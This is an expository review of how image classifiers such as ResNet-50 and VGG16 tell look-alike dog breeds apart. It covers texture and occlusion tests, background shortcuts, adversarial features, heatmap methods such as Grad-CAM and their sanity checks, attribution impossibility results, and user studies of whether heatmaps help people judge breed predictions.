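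Burgert and colleagues' tests on finer classes are more useful for understanding breed decisions. Over the 1,000 separate ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62 per cent of its accuracy after smoothing and 24 per cent after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Compared with the 16 broad categories, the loss from smoothing nearly doubled, while the loss from shuffling hardly changed. This would be expected if surface detail matters more for telling similar classes apart. But most of the broad-category pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, which probably also made them easier to classify after they were altered.

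Shuffling did more damage than smoothing in 88 per cent of the 1,000 classes. The other 120 classes could include all 118 dog breeds, though the few exceptions that the paper names are varied. Only one breed, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, is on the paper's list of classes with unusually high reliance on texture, which makes sense given its distinctive wavy coat.

Results on the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset suggest that breed decisions depend on shape. Shuffling hurt the fine-tuned ResNet-50 most and smoothing had little effect, as with the other everyday photographs tested. A ResNet-50 trained only on the pet images, without ImageNet pretraining, was more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, but it was also much less accurate, at 62 per cent against 94. None of these experiments used images that combine a malamute's coat with a husky's build, the kind of test that would matter most for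 look-alike breeds.

### Parts

Covering part of a dog tests whether the classifier's decision depends on that part. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, automated this test. Their program divides a photograph into segments of similar colour and replaces one segment at a time with the picture's average colour. If no single replacement changes the predicted class, the program keeps the one that most lowers the score for that class and tries replacing a second segment as well, adding more until the prediction changes.

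Researchers searched a photograph of a Chihuahua for segments whose removal would change the answer given by MobileNet V2, a small convolutional network. Replacing two of the 37 segments, both near the nose, changed the answer to "French bulldog". The search also picked out the nose when they started from a photograph of a French bulldog and looked for segments whose removal would yield "Chihuahua". It still picked out the nose in the Chihuahua photograph when they tried two other ways of dividing up the picture and two other ways of filling the gaps.

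Vermeire and Martens suggest that the nose is what most distinguishes the two breeds for this network, since their eyes are fairly similar. This is plausible, but the evidence is only one photograph in each direction. A flat patch over a Chihuahua's muzzle could also resemble a bulldog's flat face, so the network's answer may have changed partly because the patch added evidence for the bulldog. Chihuahuas and French bulldogs are also easy to tell apart, so the result may not apply to malamutes and huskies, whose noses are much more alike.

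Their work on tigers is more relevant to how classifiers tell look-alikes apart. They took 30 images of tigers that MobileNet V2 had mislabelled as tiger cats and searched each for segments whose removal would correct the label. They found such segments in 29 of the images. In the examples they show, the segments lie on the head and the striped fur rather than in the background.

### Resolution

Doubling the image width did little to help Kriuk and Sobhy's vision transformer on dogs, although sharper pictures should help if breeds differ mainly in fine details. Kriuk and Sobhy's main experiment tested whether it helps to look closely at selected parts of the picture.

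The system first processes a 224-pixel version of the photograph, divided into 256 cells. It ranks the cells by the network's attention, the internal weights that set how much each cell influences the summary used for classification. It then replaces the top 64 cells with versions from a 448-pixel image and classifies the mixture. For a fair comparison, the baseline network processes the whole picture at 336 pixels, which takes the same amount of computation.

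Examining chosen cells of the image more closely gained 1.74 points on aircraft, 0.94 on North American birds and 0.17 on dogs. The interval for dogs runs from −0.20 to +0.54, so there may be no gain. The system chose cells in the right place, with 93 per cent of them falling on the dog.

Kriuk and Sobhy offer four explanations but test none of them. The most interesting is that body-level cues such as proportions, coat and build identify the breed, and these are already visible at moderate resolution. The dogs may also fill so much of the frame that their details are large enough without a higher resolution. The original photographs may be too coarse, so that the 448-pixel version contains interpolated pixels instead of new detail. Finally, the network's earlier training used images selected for their similarity to sources including ImageNet, so it may have already learned the breeds before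 the experiment.

Another of their results suggests that local detail still matters. A system trained to sharpen 64 random cells did 0.94 points worse on dogs than one that chose them by attention, and 1.61 points worse on the third of photographs with the smallest dogs. This fits the second explanation rather well, since a coarse image would lose the details of small dogs in particular, but it doesn't rule out the first.

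People can often identify breeds in blurred photographs too. Murabito, Spampinato and colleagues (2017), in *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification*, taught 12 people to recognise breeds and then showed them heavily blurred Stanford Dogs photographs that sharpened every half second. The viewers named the breed after 2.6 seconds on average, when the blur was about half gone. However, they never identified 28 per cent of the pictures. People's success with coarse cues also doesn't show that a network uses the same cues.

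### Background

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, to see whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on activations from Google's Inception network. As intended, it labelled images with snow "wolf" and images without snow "husky". This is the best-known story about huskies in the field, but people often retell it wrongly, as a case of a neural network learning to rely on snow by accident.

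The example shows that an ImageNet network's activations contain information about snow, and that a classifier will use this information if snow predicts the label in its training pictures. It is not evidence that networks trained on all of ImageNet use snow to tell wolves from huskies.

Classifiers may still use a dog's surroundings to some extent. Wagner and colleagues found that InceptionV1 relies on surrounding content to recognise some objects. To stop it recognising a hockey puck or a ping-pong ball, their method had to delete pixels of the players as well. Snow, harnesses and people could be similar cues for sled dogs, and a later experiment tests the effect of people by inserting a person into husky images.

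A classifier can rely on an incidental cue that nobody would think to look for, such as which camera took the picture. Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, trained networks to tell apart two manufacturers' shampoo bottles, which differed only in how a printer had formed the code on the base, a difference that trained experts find hard to see. When each phone camera had photographed both manufacturers' bottles equally often, AlexNet reached 92.9 per cent accuracy and ResNet-34 97.4. They then retrained the networks with one pair of cameras supplying all of one manufacturer's pictures and another pair all of the other's. On a balanced test set, AlexNet fell to 57.3 per cent and ResNet-34, which had learned to recognise the cameras, fell to 50.5, about chance.

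Differences between breeds are fine-grained in the same sense, which is a reason to take incidental cues seriously. But the camera predicted the manufacturer perfectly in that training set, and nothing in ImageNet's backgrounds is likely to predict a breed nearly as well. When pictures from the two cameras were evenly mixed, the networks learned the printing difference and applied it successfully to pictures from new cameras.

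### Patterns that people cannot see

A network may use patterns in a photograph that people can't see. Adversarial examples are images with changes too slight for a person to see that make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these examples, which many researchers had regarded as malfunctions, come from non-robust features. These are patterns that do predict the label, but that people can't interpret and tiny changes can reverse.

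Their definition is easy to state for two breeds. Let y be +1 for a malamute and −1 for a husky, and let f(x) be the value of some feature on image x. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an adversary may add the worst possible change δ from a set of permitted small changes:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

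A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

If the main experiment were done with dogs, researchers would imperceptibly alter a photograph of a husky until a network classified it as a malamute, then label it "malamute". They would do the same across the whole training set with other classes, then train a new network on the results. Nearly every label would look wrong to a person. Yet *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts that a network trained on such a set learns to classify unaltered photographs. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that occur in real pictures of the target class. In one version, the visible contents of the images pointed systematically to the wrong label, and the network still learned the invisible patterns.

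Reliance on non-robust features would limit how much of a breed decision we can describe in words. If, for example, these features supplied a third of the margin between malamute and husky, a description of eyes, muzzles and coats could cover at most the other two-thirds. The experiments don't establish the actual share for any pair of breeds.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) narrows the claim. Its premise is that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and it concludes that they are not real features. This matters less for breeds than it might seem, because these classifiers learned from labels, and a pattern can influence their answers even if it is useless for any other purpose.

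The 2026 reply, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, poses a bigger problem for interpreting adversarial images. It distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. When an invisible change to a husky photo makes a classifier answer "malamute", the change may have added a pattern that real malamutes have, or it may have hit a blind spot, and the new answer alone doesn't show which.

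People can sometimes describe a pattern in an image even when they can't see it. Jackson and colleagues applied adversarial changes to their bottle photographs and amplified the changes until they were visible. The changes clustered around the printed code for the network trained on balanced data, but formed pink and green bands across blank areas of the picture for the network that had learned to recognise cameras. Nobody could see the camera's traces in the original photographs, but we can still say that the second network's output depends on which phone took the picture, and anyone can test that claim.

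### Changes too small to flip the answer

Most of these experiments count how often the network's top answer changes, which is a coarse measure. Suppose the network scores "malamute" 3 points above "husky", and the coat contributes 2 of those points. Smoothing away the coat still leaves "malamute" ahead by 1, so the answer stays the same and the coat appears not to matter. In another photograph the lead might be only 0.5, and smudging one ear would be enough to change the answer. Wagner and colleagues remark that removing small parts of an image can change the predicted breed, as expected if margins between breeds are often narrow.

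Recording the margin before and after each change would avoid this problem and show which breed gained. This needs no extra computation, because the network already calculates both logits. The colour test shows that VGG16 stopped labelling redbones correctly, but a violet redbone that it labels a bloodhound has kept most of the evidence that it is a dog, unlike one that it labels a feather boa.

Margins can also be misleading when either of two properties is enough for the network to identify a breed. For example, a Rottweiler has tan marks above its eyes and on its muzzle. If the network needs only one of these, repainting one will barely change the margin, and their effect will show only when both are repainted. With 20 candidate properties, there are 190 pairs to test, not counting groups of three.

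The experimenter also chooses how to describe the property being changed, and the network may be responding to a different one. Swapping the channels on a Rottweiler changes the hue of its markings and how strongly they contrast with the black coat in each channel. VGG16 might be responding to tan as a colour, to the border between tan and black, or to a combination found only on certain parts of the head. All three would produce the same 1.2 per cent in the table, and distinguishing them would require either a more carefully designed set of pictures or examining the neurons.

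## Why does a heatmap not say how two breeds differ?

Testing a network by altering photographs takes a new experiment for each suspected property. A heatmap is quicker to make. It is an overlay on one photograph that marks the pixels or regions credited with the prediction, and a program can compute it for any class. If the heatmap for "malamute" highlights the dog's head, we still don't know why the network chose "malamute", because a highlighted head is compatible with almost any account of how malamutes differ from huskies.

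### How programs make heatmaps

The simplest heatmap is the input gradient. For each pixel value x_i, it gives the rate at which the logit z_c of class c would change if that value changed slightly:

E_i = ∂z_c / ∂x_i

Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes how quickly a breed's score changes with each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph, all in one backward pass. A display program then shows large rates as bright pixels, often after dropping their signs.

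The gradient can miss evidence that has already had its full effect. Suppose a logit rises with the brightness of one pixel until the brightness reaches 1, then stays level, and the pixel's value is 2. The gradient at that point is zero, although the pixel has raised the logit by 1. Integrated gradients, a method that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe alongside several others, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the photograph and multiplies by the distance travelled:

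IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂z_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the right amount. The values for all pixels add up to the photograph's logit minus the baseline's logit, a property called completeness.

The baseline is usually an all-black image. Where the photograph is also black, x_i − x′_i is zero, so a Rottweiler's black coat gets no credit, however much the network depends on it.

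Occlusion uses experiment instead of calculus. A program covers one patch of the photograph, runs the network again, records how far the logit falls, and moves to the next patch. Vermeire and Martens used a related method, replacing segments of the image, to find the noses. Occlusion measures a real effect on the network, but it needs a separate run for every patch, and a covered patch can itself resemble something the network responds to.

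Class activation mapping, or CAM, uses the weights of the last layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed it for networks such as InceptionV1, in which each entry of h is the average of one channel's activations over all positions in the last convolutional layer. Let A_k(p) be the activation of channel k at position p, and w_k^c the weight from that channel to class c. The map for class c is

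M_c(p) = Σ_k w_k^c A_k(p)

The logit is a weighted sum of channel totals, so it makes no difference whether we add up the positions first or the channels first:

z_c = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_p A_k(p) = Σ_p M_c(p)

The map divides the logit exactly among the positions. Zhou and colleagues leave out the bias and the division by the number of positions, but this omission changes nothing important. A program then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, which makes it look more detailed than it is. In InceptionV1 the grid of positions is only 7 by 7, and Zhou and colleagues removed some layers to get 14 by 14.

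AlexNet has fully connected layers between its last convolution and its logits, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers so that the formula would apply, but this raised the top-1 error from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent. Adding two convolutional layers lowered the error to 44.9 per cent, but the formula then explained the modified network, not the original AlexNet.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, avoids this rebuilding. It replaces the last-layer weight with the average gradient of the logit with respect to the channel's activations, over the N positions of the grid:

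α_k^c = (1/N) Σ_p ∂z_c / ∂A_k(p)

L_c(p) = max(0, Σ_k α_k^c A_k(p))

In a network that CAM can handle, α_k^c is the CAM weight up to a constant factor. The max(0, …) removes every position where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this on the grounds that such positions probably belong to other objects in the picture. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat beside a dog, but when the choice is between two breeds for a single dog, it discards some of the evidence for telling the breeds apart.

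### Two channels, two breeds

An invented network with two channels and two positions, the head and the body, illustrates the problem. Channel 1 has activation 5 at the head and 1 at the body, and channel 2 has 4 at the head and 0 at the body. The weights for channels 1 and 2 are 2.0 and 1.0 for the malamute class, and 1.9 and 1.2 for the husky class.

| | Head | Body | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute map | 2.0 × 5 + 1.0 × 4 = 14 | 2.0 × 1 + 1.0 × 0 = 2 | 16 |
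| Husky map | 1.9 × 5 + 1.2 × 4 = 14.3 | 1.9 × 1 + 1.2 × 0 = 1.9 | 16.2 |
| Malamute minus husky | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Both maps are brightest at the head. When each is scaled to its own maximum, the body is 14 per cent as bright as the head in the malamute map and 13 per cent in the husky map, a difference too small to see. The network classifies the dog as a husky by a margin of 0.2. That margin comes entirely from the head, while the body counts slightly towards malamute.

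Even the bottom row of the table omits each channel's contribution. The −0.3 at the head is the sum of +0.5 from channel 1 and −0.8 from channel 2, so the head provides evidence for both breeds, and more for each than the −0.3 suggests.

A more extreme version of this happens in real networks. Selvaraju and colleagues took a photograph of a boxer and a cat, to which VGG-16 gave a probability of 0.40 for "boxer", and altered it imperceptibly until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, so the airliner logit exceeded the boxer logit by about 46. Yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness, which it is if the goal is to locate dogs. But someone looking at the boxer map could not tell that the network now gave "boxer" almost no probability.

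### Evidence that both breeds share

The two-channel maps look alike because the two breeds have similar weights. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in classifiers trained on look-alike species. For the same photograph, the maps for the blue grosbeak and the grandala, both blue birds, were nearly identical. The blue body raised both logits, although the species differ most visibly in wing colour.

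Their remedy is to explain a difference between logits instead of one logit. For a class c and a similar class d, they replace the Grad-CAM weight by

α_k^{c,d} = α_k^c − γ α_k^d

where γ sets how much of the similar class to subtract. By default γ is 0.6, and the method averages the result over the three most similar classes. The subtraction has to come before the max(0, …) step. Subtracting two finished heatmaps gives a different and noisier picture, because each has already lost its negative values.

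To test the method, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5 per cent of pixels that a map marked most strongly, then measured how much more the probability of the right class fell than that of its closest rival. A larger gap means the marked pixels matter more to the choice between the two. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction raised the gap from 0.174 to 0.192 on a set of 525 bird species, from 0.101 to 0.112 on the CUB birds, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on car models. The gains are fairly consistent across datasets and base methods, but at about a tenth they are small for a method that corrects such a basic flaw.

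The choice of rival class matters too. On the 525 species, comparing the right class with the network's second guess gave a gap of 0.198, while comparing it with the fourth guess gave 0.174, no better than making no comparison. A map of "what makes this a malamute" is therefore rather vague without a named alternative, even after subtraction.

At the default γ of 0.6, most of what remains is evidence that the breeds share. In the two-channel example, the husky logit minus 0.6 times the malamute logit is 16.2 − 9.6 = 6.6. The margin accounts for 0.2 of this, and shared evidence for the other 6.4. Setting γ to 1 would make the map add up to exactly the margin, before negative values are removed. Zhang and colleagues found that their measure peaked at a γ of 0.8 and then fell slightly, so full subtraction wasn't the best setting by their own test.

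The method was tested on birds, cars, aircraft and fish, but not on dogs. It also didn't help when the classifier was wrong and the ordinary map covered large areas outside the object. Wrong answers are the cases where an explanation of breed confusion would be most useful.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. They adapted existing heatmap methods to both questions, blacked out the marked pixels in steps from 10 to 90 per cent of the picture, and scored how the probabilities changed. With Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, maps contrasting one group of classes with another scored 32.5. Maps contrasting a class with its closest rival in the same group scored 22.6, and maps contrasting it with the rest of its group scored 4.5. The order was the same for nearly every method and network.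 Elisha and colleagues conclude that classes within a group are harder to explain because they share so many features. That is plausible, but the scores come from different formulas, so the size of the gaps doesn't mean much.

### The right place, but which property?

Even if the subtraction worked perfectly and the map highlighted only the muzzle, the network might be responding to the muzzle's length, a dark stripe along it, or the texture of its fur. All three would highlight the same pixels. The CAM formula loses this information because it adds up the contributions of all the channels at each position, and only the channels distinguish one detected property from another. A position that gets 10 from a channel for muzzle shape and 4 from a channel for fur has the same total, 14, as one that gets 4 from the first and 10 from the second.

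For the same reason, a heatmap that marked a Rottweiler's tan patches couldn't settle which property of those patches VGG16 depends on.

In *Explaining the Unexplained*, Kumar, Wong and Taylor (2017) fine-tuned a VGG network on ten breeds from Stanford Dogs. Its accuracy was low, at 58.74 per cent, but they were not trying for a high score. In correctly classified photographs, the heatmaps marked distinctive parts of each breed. The heatmaps for the true breed marked the same parts in two misclassified photographs, one of a Chihuahua that the network called a Shih-Tzu and one of a ridgeback that it called an Afghan hound. Checking only whether the network used sensible parts of the dog would have missed both errors.

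CLEAR, a method for reducing this decision ambiguity, adds the class to the map. It projects the response for each of the ten classes back onto the photograph and colours every pixel according to the class with the strongest response there. On the Chihuahua, the strong responses were for Shih-Tzu, and on the ridgeback they were for Afghan hound. This improves on a heatmap by showing which breed each region favoured, but we still don't know what about the Chihuahua's face counted towards Shih-Tzu. It could have been the size of the eyes, long hair, or a shadow.

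Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to connect locations with named attributes. They mapped where a classifier found the difference between two bird species, then made maps for written descriptions of the attributes that the CUB dataset lists as different between the two, and compared the locations. In one case the classifier's map fell mainly on the crest, and the other two listed attributes were elsewhere. This narrows down what the classifier might be using, but it can't show whether the classifier uses the crest's shape or its colour, and the method can only find attributes that someone has already listed. Other methods attribute the margin to named concepts instead of places.

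Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that although Grad-CAM easily locates a cat, its coarse map leaves it unclear why the network calls it a "tiger cat". They therefore multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, is a sharp picture in which stripes, pointed ears and eyes stand out. It seems to show what the network detected much better than the coarse map does.

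### Sharp pictures from random networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down until no learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced strikingly similar images. The stripes and ears in a Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM image could therefore be there because the cat has them, whether or not the network uses them.

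When integrated gradients was applied to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of randomization. The sizes of the values kept roughly their old ranking, largely because the formula multiplies every gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. But their signs became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. This can seriously mislead someone comparing breeds, because the sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, and many displays omit it.

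In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels instead of randomizing the weights. They trained small networks on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing, until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit, even though the network had been trained on random labels.

These checks became standard. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight check to the maps of a new transformer. But the checks have also drawn two substantial objections.

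Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this result was partly due to the photographs. Most ImageNet pictures have one object in the middle, so maps from trained and untrained networks could both reasonably mark that object. Yona and Greenfeld built a task in which the maps should differ. Each image joined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on this task, but marked both pictures for an untrained network, so the method depends on the network to some extent. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the check but conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

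Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method producing random noise would get the best possible score on the check, because its map would be completely different every time. They also point out that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers of VGG-16 barely respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output much whether the upper layers are trained or random, and a faithful map should leave it dark in both cases. In an occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect of covering parts of the picture better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients did.

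The objections seem right, and ranking methods by this check alone would be a mistake. But they don't make Guided Backpropagation suitable for telling breeds apart. Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that, on a photograph containing a boxer and a cat, its maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were nearly identical. A method that can't separate a dog from a cat in the same picture is unlikely to separate a malamute from a husky. Breed photographs also have one dog in the middle, which is the case Yona and Greenfeld warn about, so a map that marks the dog is poor evidence that the method reflects the network.

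### Same credit, opposite behaviour

Even a method that passes every check may not support the conclusions people draw from it. Suppose two networks each compute a logit from a single number, the brightness of a dog's eyes, and both give 0 at the black baseline and 1 at the brightness in the photograph. At that brightness, the logit is still rising in one network but has peaked and is falling in the other. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it must assign the eyes a score of 1 in both networks, even though making the eyes slightly brighter would raise the logit in the first and lower it in the second.

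Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem with three premises:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the logit is a plain sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the credit that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others.
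- The family of possible networks is rich enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces that behave in any chosen way near the photograph. Ordinary ReLU networks satisfy this.
- The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood of the photograph that we are asking about. A black image does.

Now suppose someone wants to decide between two behaviours near the photograph, such as "the logit rises with this input" and "the logit falls", and may apply any rule to the credits. Let the rule's sensitivity be its worst success rate over all networks with one behaviour, and its specificity its worst success rate over all networks with the other. Then

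specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on each and meets this limit exactly, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof constructs two networks that behave in the two ways near the photograph. Further from it, their outputs change to offset that difference, so both networks receive the same credit.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since training might never produce the theorem's worst cases. They trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and checked whether the credit given to a single pixel predicted what happened when that pixel changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, and on these images so did simpler methods, including the plain gradient. Single pixels are a harsh test, because people explain a dog's breed by larger features. The experiments did not test groups of pixels, although the theorem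 extends to groups of inputs.

The plain gradient still correctly shows whether a logit is sensitive to a small enough change, and the theorem doesn't directly cover CAM or Grad-CAM, which assign credit to places in a late layer rather than to input values. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that crediting single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also proves a positive result for methods that credit whole groups at once.

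Agreement between attribution methods is limited evidence that their heatmaps are correct, since the methods may agree because they share assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to assign similar credit to input features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that when features vary together, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. The result is relevant to sled dogs because their eye colour, markings and build tend to vary together. One network might rely mostly on the eyes and an equally accurate one on the markings, so a ranking that is correct for the first would be wrong for the second.

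Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the network, then running the network many times to answer it. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90 per cent reliability whether a network is sensitive to any of ten pixels, assuming a limit on how fast its output can change. Recolouring a Rottweiler and watching the logits is the same approach with fewer runs.

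### What a heatmap does establish

Heatmaps are good at locating objects. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each class activation map, using a version of InceptionV1 trained without bounding boxes. For 57 per cent of ImageNet validation images, at least one of the network's top five guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box.

The marked regions also contain evidence that helps tell look-alike classes apart. On the CUB birds, a classifier using features from the same network identified 63.0 per cent of whole photographs correctly. When Zhou and colleagues cropped the photographs to the region the map marked, accuracy rose to 67.8 per cent, close to the 70.5 per cent they got with boxes drawn by people. But a map may well mark the dog, and even its head, without showing which breed the head is evidence for or why.

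CAM's values add up to the logit, so if the head accounts for 14 of a logit of 16, that is exactly how much the activations at that location contributed. But these activations are in the last convolutional layer, where each one depends on a wide area of the photograph, so some of what appears at the head may come from the neck or the background.

Heatmaps are perhaps most useful for suggesting what to test. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search, and its accuracy on a more balanced test set was only 82 per cent. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that the network was using gender. They counted the training pictures and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. The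 maps showed only locations, so the counting and retraining were needed to test the suspicion about gender. If a map highlighted the snow behind every husky, the same checks would be needed.

A dark region is harder to interpret than a bright one. If one channel contributes +5 at the legs and another contributes −5, CAM is zero there. Grad-CAM also shows zero wherever the total is negative, so the legs could be decisive evidence against a breed and still be the darkest part of its map.

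## Do heatmaps help people judge a breed prediction?

A heatmap that doesn't show what the evidence is could still be useful if it helped people notice when the network gets the breed wrong. Several research groups have tested this on volunteers, but few of the studies used dog images and none recruited dog experts.

### Judging ResNet-34's labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran the main test on dogs in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They asked 320 lay people to decide whether ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs. Participants saw each photograph with the network's label and confidence, and answered yes or no. Before each question, they saw a short definition of the class and three typical photographs of it.

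One group had only this information. Each of the others also had one visual aid:

- a Grad-CAM map for the label;
- a map from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the label's score as high as possible;
- a salient-object map, in which a separate program marks the main object without using ResNet-34, so it can't reveal anything about the network's reasons;
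- the three nearest neighbours, meaning the training photographs of the predicted class that produce the most similar activations in ResNet-34's last convolutional layer.

For each dataset, the researchers used 150 photographs that the network had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled, and 150 adversarial images, which it also mislabelled. Participants saw a random mix of these. Their average accuracy, in per cent, was:

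| Aid | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the salient-object map, and the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly from one another. On dogs, extremal perturbation and nearest neighbours were significantly worse than both confidence alone and the salient-object map. No other difference on dogs was significant, so the one-point drop with Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance.

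Two-thirds of the labels in this mix were wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, better than any group's average on dogs. A group can therefore score badly just because its aid made people more willing to accept labels.

### Ordinary photographs

Half of the unaltered photographs were correctly labelled, so the results for them can show how much people trusted the labels separately from how well they judged them. The next table gives the percentages of right and wrong dog labels that each group accepted. The difference between the two percentages measures how well people told right labels from wrong ones, and would be zero for someone who guessed. The last column gives the same difference for ImageNet.

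| Aid | Right dog labels accepted | Wrong dog labels accepted | Gap, dogs | Gap, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 75.14 | 58.29 | 16.85 | 46.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.85 | 60.53 | 17.32 | 48.52 |
| Extremal perturbation | 79.03 | 67.52 | 11.51 | 46.98 |
| Salient-object map | 71.17 | 53.82 | 17.35 | 44.19 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.56 | 66.99 | 12.57 | 52.61 |

On dog images, every group accepted more than half of the wrong labels. Grad-CAM made people slightly more likely to accept both right and wrong labels, so the gap between the two acceptance rates stayed almost the same. Extremal perturbation and nearest neighbours made people much more likely to accept wrong labels.

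Trusting the labels more helps in everyday use, because most of ResNet-34's labels are right. Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy on the original datasets by weighting easy, medium and hard photographs by how common they are. On ImageNet, people given only confidence scores reached 84.79 per cent, and the best heatmap group reached 88.77. A simple rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence scored 80.79. But even people shown the salient-object map scored about 6 points above the rule, so much of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than explaining the network.

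On dogs, the same kind of rule scored 81.14 per cent, while people given confidence scores alone scored 76.45 per cent. The paper correctly concludes that people given heatmaps did worse on dogs than the machine would have done alone, but so did people given only confidence scores. Applying the weights to the published figures for each group of photographs gives people with Grad-CAM heatmaps a score of roughly 80 per cent, about 3 points above confidence alone. People shown nearest neighbours scored 82.88 per cent, largely because they accepted 97 per cent of the easy, correct labels. These comparisons with the rule are rough because the study left out photographs in some ranges of confidence.

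For both heatmap methods, the overlap between the map and a hand-drawn box around the dog had almost no correlation with whether people judged the label correctly.

### The Eskimo dog labelled malamute

In one of the mislabelled photographs, ResNet-34 called an Eskimo dog a malamute. The Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps for "malamute" marked the dog's whole face. Nguyen and colleagues report that maps like this persuaded people to accept wrong labels. The face is a sensible place to look when identifying either breed, so marking it doesn't show which label is right. The nearest neighbours didn't help either, because they were photographs of malamutes, which look much like Eskimo dogs to most people.

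People shown the salient-object map rejected such labels more often. The map marked the whole body here, and it marked irrelevant areas in another case, where a flat-coated retriever was labelled Newfoundland. The researchers think that people expected a specific explanation and distrusted the network when they didn't get one. If so, people caught more errors because the map was bad, and they also rejected more correct labels. But the researchers based this explanation on selected examples and didn't test it separately. "Eskimo dog, husky" is also one of ImageNet's more doubtful classes, so the network's answer may not have been wrong.

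In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found the same persuasive effect with birds. They divided 950 participants into groups of 50, and each group tested one kind of explanation on one task. Most of the tests showed no class names, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps for a bird classifier believed 72.4 per cent of its correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

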